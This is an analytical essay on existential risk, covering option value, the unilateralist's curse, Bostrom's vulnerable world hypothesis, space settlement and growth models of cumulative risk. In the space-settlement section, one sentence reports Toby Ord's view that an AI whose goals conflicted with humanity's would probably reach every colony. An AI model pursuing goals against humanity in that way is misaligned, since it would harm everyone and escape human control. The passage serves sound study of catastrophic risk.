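Suppose a civilization can already secure a future worth 100, and a new capability adds two possible futures, one worth 110 and one worth nothing. A civilization that always chose the best future would gain 10. If there is a chance e that it ends up with the worthless future by mistake, the expected value with the capability is 110 × (1 − e), which is less than 100 once e is above about 9 per cent. The waiting example also assumes that people act on what they learn. If they would go ahead with a harmful technique one time in five, perhaps because someone had already invested in it, waiting would be worth 14 instead of 16.

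An option can do harm even if its owner never wants to use it. Banks fit some safes with time locks so that a robber can't force a clerk to open them on demand. Similarly, a country that could destroy its neighbour's forces in a surprise attack may have no intention of doing so, but the neighbour may still build up its own forces or strike first. Giving up the option might make both countries safer, but that may be difficult because people would still know how to build the weapons after dismantling them.

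A bad option also differs from one that ends all further choice. Someone who orders a bad dish can order something else next time, but nobody can choose again after extinction.

The waiting example changes a great deal if the harmful case is an existential catastrophe that would prevent choices worth 10,000 in total. Using the technique now is then worth 18 − 1,000, or −982. Research that catches half of the harmful cases is no longer nearly enough. It would have to catch more than 98.4 per cent of them to make waiting, and then using the technique if it looked safe, better than never using it.

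### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported one or two dozen European rabbits. He reportedly expected them to do little harm and to provide some hunting and "a touch of home". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have introduced rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin decided to do it.

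Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of many actors can take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgment, somebody will take it more often than is good for them all. If each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

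1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose that a hundred actors each have a 1 per cent chance of taking a ruinous step. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. To bring the total risk down to 1 per cent, each actor's chance would have to be about one in ten thousand.

By the break-even test, a capability held by one such actor is worth having if it makes the future a little over 1 per cent better. If a hundred such actors hold it, it would have to make the future about 2.7 times as good.

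Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who takes a unilateral step is usually the one with the most favourable estimate of it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, no actor is selfish or biased in favour of acting. In one version, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four actors, at least one goes ahead about half the time.

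Bostrom and colleagues also note that some people could have acquired a capability but chose not to because they thought using it would be harmful. The people who do have a dangerous capability may therefore be unusually optimistic about it. If so, a vote among them could be as misleading as each one's private judgment.

The curse can also prevent good things from happening. If a step needs everybody's agreement, the most pessimistic actor decides whether it happens. If a treaty to clean up a shared sea needed a hundred signatures, and each party had a 1 per cent chance of mistakenly refusing, the treaty would fail 63 per cent of the time. Giving everyone a veto is therefore not a general remedy, because although it reduces the number of harmful steps, it also blocks too many useful ones.

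Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become just enough less likely to act (or veto) alone to cancel the bias. They could pool what they know, hold a majority vote, or defer to an existing law. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. People who can't communicate could demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In a version of the model where steps are as likely to be good as bad, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four actors only if it is above 1.

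This suggests that the 63 per cent figure is too high for actors who understand their situation. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether the curse applies to agents depends on how they reason. The figure also assumes that the actors err independently. If they all relied on the same report and would all make the same mistake, the chance of ruin would be 1 per cent, however many there were.

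Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. Humanity also survived every past maverick's mistakes, so their good record is weak evidence about existential risks, where a single mistake would be fatal.

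### Preserving options and adding them

The EA Forum's *Option value an introductory guide* notes that effective altruists have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk. The argument is good if, as Bostrom suggests, people do not yet know which future is best. But it supports preserving the options humanity already has, and it doesn't automatically extend to acquiring new ones.

Let V be the value of the choices that a civilization can already expect to have later. Suppose that a new capability would add G to that value, and would also bring an added chance q of losing every choice. By the break-even test, the capability is worth adding when

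G > q × V / (1 − q).

Because the risk applies to all of V, a civilization with good prospects should require a larger benefit from each new capability than one with poor prospects.

G depends on how different the new options are from the old ones. If a restaurant already serves fish and steak, a second way of cooking fish adds little, while a vegetarian dish might add a lot for a diner who might not want meat or fish tomorrow. Uncertainty about values can therefore be a reason to gain capabilities as well as to be cautious. People who don't know what they will want have more use for an option unlike any they already have, provided they could use it well and leave it alone when they should.

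Often people can also choose when to add a capability. If they can still add it later, they can get most of G either way, so that part is no reason to add it now. Waiting also keeps more options open, because nobody can reliably take a capability away once many people have it. Neither point always holds. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can mean missing an opportunity altogether.

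## How new capabilities create and remove dangers

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops Bostrom's 2013 image of invention as drawing balls from an urn into a full argument. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, and Bostrom thinks this was luck, since people have not been particularly careful or wise about technology.

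Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, but nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have made a bomb from common household materials. Szilard could have kept the idea secret, but other physicists would soon have had it too. A government could have closed every physics department, but the students would have wondered why, and some of them would have worked out the answer. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, the government might have tried to confiscate the materials, which were in every home. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, and they can be executed on the spot for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic version,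 society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns when civilization recovers.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

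- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

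Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share. But many events of this size would not be existential catastrophes, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic political change, and people might accept a great deal of change to prevent a nuclear war that left survivors. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but does not develop it. Somebody could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think new capabilities bring little existential risk.

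Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the Szilard story "easy nukes". It illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilization. How easy it must be depends on how much damage each attack does. If a weapon destroys one city, hundreds of people would have to use it separately, but if a single attack could kill billions, one small group would be enough, even if it needed a year to prepare. People in the apocalyptic residual want the destruction, whereas the unilateralist's curse arises among well-meaning people who misjudge a step.

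Ordinary motives can be just as dangerous. Late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both had missile submarines that an enemy could not expect to destroy, so neither side could attack without suffering retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived nearly unharmed. Even if both had wanted peace, each would have been afraid to wait. He calls this case "safe first strike". It is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating.

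In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have an incentive to do a little harm, though none of them can do much alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Cheaper fossil fuels would have made the problem even harder. Billions of people making choices such as driving a car could then have devastated civilization together.

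Finally, everyone might agree to use a technology that turns out to have a hidden flaw. Bostrom calls this a Type-0 vulnerability and illustrates it with "surprising strangelets", a scenario in which a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into a different form and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but such analyses can be wrong. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

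An accident can also result from rivalry. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and known that ten more years of study would settle the question. Waiting would have been enormously valuable for humanity, but the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts this as a problem of incentives, since he reserves Type-0 for cases where people would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated.

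### Why most remedies fall short

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and much more effective global governance.

Stopping all development is unrealistic and would amount to permanent stagnation. Avoiding particularly dangerous research and trying to develop protections before the dangers they guard against are more sensible. But these measures do not solve the problem if some form of destruction remains easier than defence even at technological maturity.

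Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce that risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. A rough calculation shows why. He thinks it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, and one in a million would be about 8,000 people today. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so suppose that one to ten is as likely as ten to a hundred, and so on up to 8,000. Halving the group helps only if the required number is between 4,000 and 8,000. On these assumptions, the chance of that is log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent.

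Motives matter more when only a few states can do the damage. The ability to launch a first strike safely would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But when everybody gains from some harmful activity, modest changes in character do little. Suppose people would now join in if it saved them more than 1 per cent of their income. If they became twice as altruistic and joined in only if it saved them more than 2 per cent, they would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

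Bostrom also finds limits to more specific measures. Secrecy fails when others rediscover the dangerous idea. Restricting materials fails if everyone already has them, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. If one laboratory or country becomes more cautious, it helps little when others are less careful.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. He gives the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". Software examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total.

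Such a system might stop individuals from destroying cities, but it would not stop a government from launching a first strike. It could even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need an authority that could settle the most dangerous disputes between states and make every country police its own territory. He argues that the system and the authority together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make further technological development safe. They would protect less against pure accidents, because even well-coordinated people would have chosen to go ahead.

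### Protection that narrows the options

These protections might preserve humanity's technological options while removing political and personal ones. People could lose the chance to live unobserved, leave a state they disliked or try another form of government. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views. He also warns that a world government captured by the wrong group might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live. If people are as confused about value as he suggested in 2013, such a government would make their mistakes much harder to correct, and it could itself be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever.

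Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis provides a reason in favour of the protections, not that their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If it is false, that reason disappears, and the good results of free research so far become better evidence of its future results.

Even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, a world government might not reduce the danger as much as he suggests. He writes that with effective global governance, the solution to the problem of a safe first strike becomes "trivial", because the authority would forbid such strikes. But a government with the power to solve a problem may still fail to solve it. Many governments that could tax pollution subsidize it instead. A world government would also want to stay in power, which would give it a reason to suppress any invention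 that might strengthen its opponents, including inventions that would protect people. And it might keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom suggests that it could retain a nuclear arsenal in case some country tried to build one. That would reduce the danger of war between states, but a civil war over control of the arsenal could be just as destructive.

Harsh policing might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism drives people into the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who despises humanity after her treatment in China's Cultural Revolution and invites aliens to invade. More surveillance could then produce more extremists, who would seem to justify still more surveillance. The idea is plausible, though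 a novel is weak evidence for it. The calculation about motives also limits the effect's importance, because if halving the residual would reduce the risk by about 8 per cent, doubling it would raise the risk by only about as much.

Bostrom argues that if we wait for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system, there may not be enough time. The system would take years to build, while a discovery could be misused within days or hours. He suggests that a country could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. That would spare people much of the daily intrusion, but a later government could switch everything on. To reduce this danger, he proposes requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system.

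Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether surveillance could come with very strong guarantees of liberty, so that it stopped catastrophes and left people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that people have made so little effort to achieve this. Most existing surveillance systems were designed with little outside oversight and put the regime's interests first. But he has not yet proposed a design, so it is too early to count on surveillance that prevents catastrophes without reducing freedom.

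### What could count as evidence

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns all the technologies humanity might ever have, so nobody can test it in the usual way. Nielsen points out that it also concerns combinations of technologies. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if its institutions remain as they are. He thinks many people who work on technology assume without argument that they live in a Friendly World.

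The most obvious evidence for that view is that civilization has survived a great many inventions. Suppose that humanity has made 1,000 major inventions without a black ball, and that every invention has the same unknown chance of being one. If all values of that chance seemed equally likely at the outset, the probability of at least one black ball among the next 1,000 is 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent. A long safe record is therefore good evidence that black balls are rare, but much weaker evidence that humanity could go on for as long again without finding one. The assumption that all inventions are equally risky also favours that view, since recent ones are far more powerful than most earlier ones.

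A further difficulty is that if the danger is extinction, nobody would be alive to record a failure. This matters less for Bostrom's version of the hypothesis. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, so it is real evidence that no invention is known to have caused one.

Another argument for a friendly world is that if some simple process could destroy everything, it would already have occurred in nature. Nielsen replies that natural processes arrange matter more or less at random, and that even billions of years produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. People who understand what they are looking for can search directly.

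Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains that have a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and one sufficiently hot fire might spread across the whole planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then it would be easy to start the fire. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example needs only to be possible to show that a world can seem friendly for a long time and still be vulnerable.

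Bostrom notes that countries successfully cooperated to stop damaging the ozone layer, but decades of effort have produced only limited nuclear disarmament. One estimate he cites puts the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers during the Cold War below 50 per cent, while other scholars think the risk was always very low. If the pessimistic estimate is right, humanity has already survived one severe vulnerability mainly by luck.

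Ćirković wants to replace some of this guesswork with a map. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, although engineers develop each technology from existing ones through many steps of testing and improvement. He suggests charting these connections in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. (Bostrom does suggest a milder version of this, in which the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour.)

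Ćirković concedes that the project may look hopelessly complex, but he lists experts who wrongly declared things impossible. Orville Wright, for instance, said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. These cases are a good reason not to dismiss the project, but they don't show that it would succeed. A partial map could still be useful, because people need only enough warning to avoid the worst branches.

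The map could be dangerous, however, because it would show members of the apocalyptic residual where to look. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by producing harmful information. The map's makers would have to keep parts of it secret, but Bostrom expects such secrets to leak or be rediscovered.

### Whether settling space would make humanity safer

New capabilities can also remove dangers, including natural ones. For example, being able to deflect asteroids makes a civilization safer. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a "bleeding world" that loses value even if nobody invents anything dangerous, perhaps because people keep dying of old age or because a natural disaster could strike while humanity waits for better technology. Going without new capabilities would also be dangerous in such a world.

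Most protective technologies counter one danger each, but space settlement is supposed to help against many. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) sets out the argument that a disaster can end humanity only if it reaches every group of people, and that self-sustaining settlements on other worlds would be "catastrophe independent", meaning a disaster in one need not cause a disaster in another. Bostrom's 2013 case for the safety of a mature civilization relied partly on this point.

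How well this works depends on which disasters humanity faces. Count the Earth as one settlement. Let p be the chance that a local disaster destroys any given settlement, independently of the rest, and let s be the chance of a shared disaster that destroys them all. With n settlements, the chance of losing everybody is

s + (1 − s) × pⁿ.

The table compares two situations in which the risk is the same as long as everyone lives on Earth.

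| Number of settlements | Chance of losing all: local danger 10 per cent, shared danger 1 per cent | Chance of losing all: local danger 1 per cent, shared danger 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 per cent | 10.9 per cent |
| 2 | 2.0 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| 3 | 1.1 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| 10 | 1.0 per cent | 10.0 per cent |

A second settlement removes more than four-fifths of the risk if most of the danger is local, but even ten settlements remove less than a tenth if most of it is shared. An asteroid impact is clearly local. As Gottlieb reports, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks an AI whose goals conflicted with humanity's would probably reach every colony if it reached the Earth. In his view, settlements remove only the part of the risk they do not share. Pandemics are harder to classify, because a journey of several months would act as a quarantine against an accidental outbreak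 but perhaps not against a deliberate attack.

A settlement must also be able to survive alone. If a Mars colony needed supplies from Earth, any disaster that ended the shipments would kill the colonists as well. Gottlieb cites an estimate that it would take at least a hundred years to build a colony that could feed a million people. Colonies are therefore unlikely to help with the dangers of the next few decades.

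Refuges on Earth might provide some of the same protection as space settlements at a lower cost. The risk researcher Seth Baum and colleagues raised this objection. Gottlieb (2022) replies in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* that underground or undersea refuges would not protect people from a massive asteroid, and that the cost of reaching orbit has already fallen by a factor of twenty. That drop makes settlements more affordable, but it doesn't make them cheaper than refuges.

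### The dangers of leaving the Earth

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement would make humanity less safe. He expects more violent wars, the use of asteroids as weapons, weaker restraints on dangerous technologies and a greater risk of totalitarian rule. He also fears that settlers would become so different from other people, culturally or even biologically, that they would effectively be aliens, and that new technologies in space would bring unforeseen hazards. According to a review in *The New Atlantis*, he does favour a more limited space programme.

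Many of the dangers Deudney describes would be shared. Suppose that founding a second settlement also raised the shared danger. In the table's mostly local case, the shared danger could rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent before humanity was worse off than on one planet. In the mostly shared case, it could rise only from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent. Anyone who thinks that most existential risk comes from shared dangers should therefore take very seriously even a small chance that Deudney is right.

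The ability to deflect asteroids both removes and creates danger, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Gottlieb answers that spacecraft based around the solar system could reach threatening asteroids sooner than spacecraft launched from the Earth, so the added danger of an attack has to be weighed against the reduced danger of a natural impact. A reply to Deudney in The Space Review argues that asteroids would make poor weapons. It also objects that Deudney never compares the threats he describes with what would happen without space settlements, and concludes that settlements would make most existential threats catastrophic instead.

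Distance is harder to assess because it has two opposite effects. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. Torres worries that no government could keep the peace across such distances, so colonies would fear and fight one another. An academic paper by Torres describes "every second of delayed colonization" as desirable, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Bostrom (2003), by contrast, counted each second of delay as a loss.

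But the distances that prevent government also make war harder. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that wars between distant planets would be difficult and probably pointless. Deudney sees a danger in settlements within the solar system, which he compares to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The essay replies that powerful weapons don't matter if nobody can deliver them. That reply is more convincing for colonies around other stars than for a base on the Moon, which is only a few days away.

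In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković finds the picture of endless conflict largely flawed. He worries that people will take it too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future. He has also suggested that settlers could test risky technologies far from other people. That would help with accidents that have only local effects, but not with inventions that others can copy.

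Settling space would also affect how well people live, not just whether humanity survives. Gottlieb describes a scenario in which ten billion people on Earth live about as well as people do now, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems from a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million on Mars are in even worse health. He argues that this could be better than having no colonies, as long as the settlers' lives are worth living. Somebody who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could disagree, even if the colonies made extinction less likely. If pressed, Gottlieb would say that humanity should settle space, but without much confidence. He adds that the argument for settlement does not require people to start now.

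Settling space may also conflict with Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world. Policing and global governance work only if they reach everyone, but distant colonies are useful partly because they are hard to reach. Gottlieb borrows a rough limit from the history of empires, that a government can't rule people if a message takes more than about three months to reach them, or an army more than about six. Mars is within that limit, so a world government could probably extend its rule there. The colony would then protect humanity from an asteroid but not from that government's mistakes. Colonists at the nearest star, more than four light-years away, might survive even if the government at home became a tyranny, but that government could do almost nothing to stop them from developing a black ball.

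## Whether faster development raises or lowers total risk

Some new capabilities bring dangers and others remove them, so the pace of development affects how long people live with each danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up for as long as a civilization stays in a given condition, from step risk (more plainly, transition risk), which comes from moving into a new condition.

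Asteroids are a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that if nobody can deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Switching on a new kind of machine for the first time is a transition risk. The danger is the same whether people spend one year or ten preparing, unless they use the extra years to make the machine safer.

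In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares the distinction to mountaineering. Each day high on the mountain is dangerous, and so is each stretch of the climb. Climbers who slow down spend more days at altitude but still climb the same stretches.

An EA Forum post infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural dangers are typically state risks and the much larger human-made dangers are typically transition risks. This inference is hasty, because some human-made dangers are also state risks. People made nuclear weapons, for example, but the chance of a nuclear war builds up with every year that the weapons exist. The case for speed depends heavily on how much of the danger comes from technologies people already have and how much from those they are about to develop.

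### Crossing a dangerous stretch faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world in which all the danger is state risk. It counts only extinction and equally complete losses of human welfare as existential catastrophes. Under Bostrom's classification, a contented society that stopped developing would be a catastrophe by definition. Here it would not, so any argument against stopping has to show that stopping is dangerous.

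Let δ be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given survival so far. The chance of surviving for T years is then

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

Cumulative risk is the integral of the hazard rate over time. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, cumulative risk is 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent rather than 10 because each year's risk applies only if civilization has survived until then.

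Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology keeps advancing, civilization passes through each level exactly once, so they can add up the danger level by level instead of year by year:

∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances at level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time civilization spends there. If technology advances twice as fast, civilization spends half as long at each level and faces half the cumulative risk. In the example, a civilization that crossed the same stretch in 50 years would have a cumulative risk of 0.05 and a 4.9 per cent chance of catastrophe.

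If the next few levels of development are more dangerous than the present one, faster development makes the annual risk rise sooner, so people living through it might think it was making them less safe. But it also shortens the whole dangerous period, and the chance of surviving depends on the total risk over that period.

Faster development lowers the risk from a dangerous technology only if it shortens the time between that technology and a defence against it. Suppose a weapon creates a risk of 0.1 per cent a year until somebody invents a defence. If the weapon arrives ten years early and the defence arrives on its original date, people face ten more years of danger, which adds about 1 percentage point to their cumulative risk. If both arrive ten years early, the number of dangerous years stays the same.

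Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough, cumulative risk is finite and faster development lowers it. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at the original speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely, and a lasting increase in speed might make survival possible. For instance, suppose the hazard rate is 1/A. If A grows as 1 + t, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. If A grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk adds up to 1, and civilization has a 37 per cent chance of surviving forever.

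### What happens to a civilization that stops

A civilization that stops at a risky level faces the same hazard rate forever. At 0.1 per cent a year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Bostrom's hovering rocket, which crashes when its fuel runs out, is in a similar position.

Returning to an earlier stage of development wouldn't reduce the danger for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

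In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner concludes that "it is stagnation that is risky". But even if stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually, that could take a very long time. An online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, considers a civilization that is still fairly safe but has a high peak of danger ahead. It is not so clear that such a civilization should hurry towards the peak.

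Suppose the present hazard rate is only 0.001 per cent a year, and that reaching safe, advanced technology means accepting a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A civilization that stopped developing technology would take about 69,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Someone who cared only about the next few thousand years would therefore want to stop, while someone who hoped for a billion years would want to go ahead eventually but might still want to prepare first. A thousand-year pause would carry a risk of about 1 per cent, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching that technology safely from 50 per cent to above about 50.5 per cent.

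At a present hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, only 37 per cent of civilizations would survive the same pause, so even a perfectly safe crossing afterward would leave them worse off than going ahead at once. Anyone who wants a long pause must therefore believe that the world is already quite safe, or that people could make it much safer without new technology.

The model assumes that the hazard rate depends only on technology, which rules out that last possibility. In reality, people can dismantle weapons or improve their early-warning systems even when technology is not advancing.

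### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding up its development would mean betting without evidence that the trend will reverse.

In the first version of the theory, from 2020, Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason for expecting a reversal. A society divides its workers and researchers between producing things to consume, C, and producing safety, H. The hazard rate is

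δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant, so consumption raises the hazard rate and safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They therefore move effort from consumption to safety, and the hazard rate rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve when pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer, so Aschenbrenner's version is an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

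In "Existential Risk and Growth", Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth would raise risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He also found that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research gets harder quickly.

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler model. Technology A fixes the most that people could consume, and society chooses what fraction x of this to consume. It gives up the rest for safety, whether by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous methods of production. Consumption is A × x, and the hazard rate is

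δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if people go on consuming the same fraction. Because β is greater than α, people can always reduce the danger by keeping their consumption level and spending all further growth on safety. For example, let α be 1 and β be 2, and suppose technology doubles. If people still consume the same fraction, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, they consume half the former fraction, and the hazard rate falls by half. (The condition that β is greater than 1 means that the first sacrifices buy more safety than later ones.)

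How much safety people want depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, which economists measure with a number called γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their main example. The values below show how valuable a year of life is at different levels of consumption if γ is 1.5 and a life no better than death counts as 0.

| Consumption | Value of a year | Share of that value lost by giving up a tenth of consumption |
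|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 5.4 per cent |
| 16 | 1.50 | 1.8 per cent |
| 64 | 1.75 | 0.8 per cent |

The richest people in the table would lose only 0.8 per cent of a year's value by giving up a tenth of their consumption, while the poorest would lose 5.4 per cent. The rich also have more to lose if they die, so they are willing to give up a much larger fraction of their consumption for the same reduction in risk.

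In the model, a planner divides resources between consumption and safety to get the most value over time, counting later years for less than earlier ones. While technology is poor, the planner consumes everything and lets the hazard rate rise. Later, spending on safety becomes worthwhile, and the hazard rate then falls. The planner makes this shift without needing any special concern for the distant future.

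Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year, and the hazard rate falls at a steady percentage rate, so civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is below 1, extra consumption remains valuable enough that the planner always accepts some fixed hazard rate, which makes catastrophe certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is also too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic estimates that put γ above 1.

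They illustrate the curve with technology that grows 2 per cent a year from 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the present hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure often quoted from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. In this example, the hazard rate peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

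These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not a forecast, but they show that the dangerous period could be long. Under them, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the peak.

The decline would be faster if safety were cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years could cut that decade's risk by at least a twentieth. On that estimate, β would be more than 86 instead of 2, and the hazard rate would eventually fall by about 1 per cent a year.

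In this model, growth helps partly by shortening the dangerous period and partly by making people rich enough to want strict safety sooner. The expectation of growth also helps before any growth happens, because people have more reason to protect a better future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes Aschenbrenner's version of the trade-off as accepting a bigger risk each year to have fewer dangerous years.

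Catastrophe can be certain even if technology never stops improving. With the numbers in the illustration, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for civilization to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, so growth as the fourth power is too slow.

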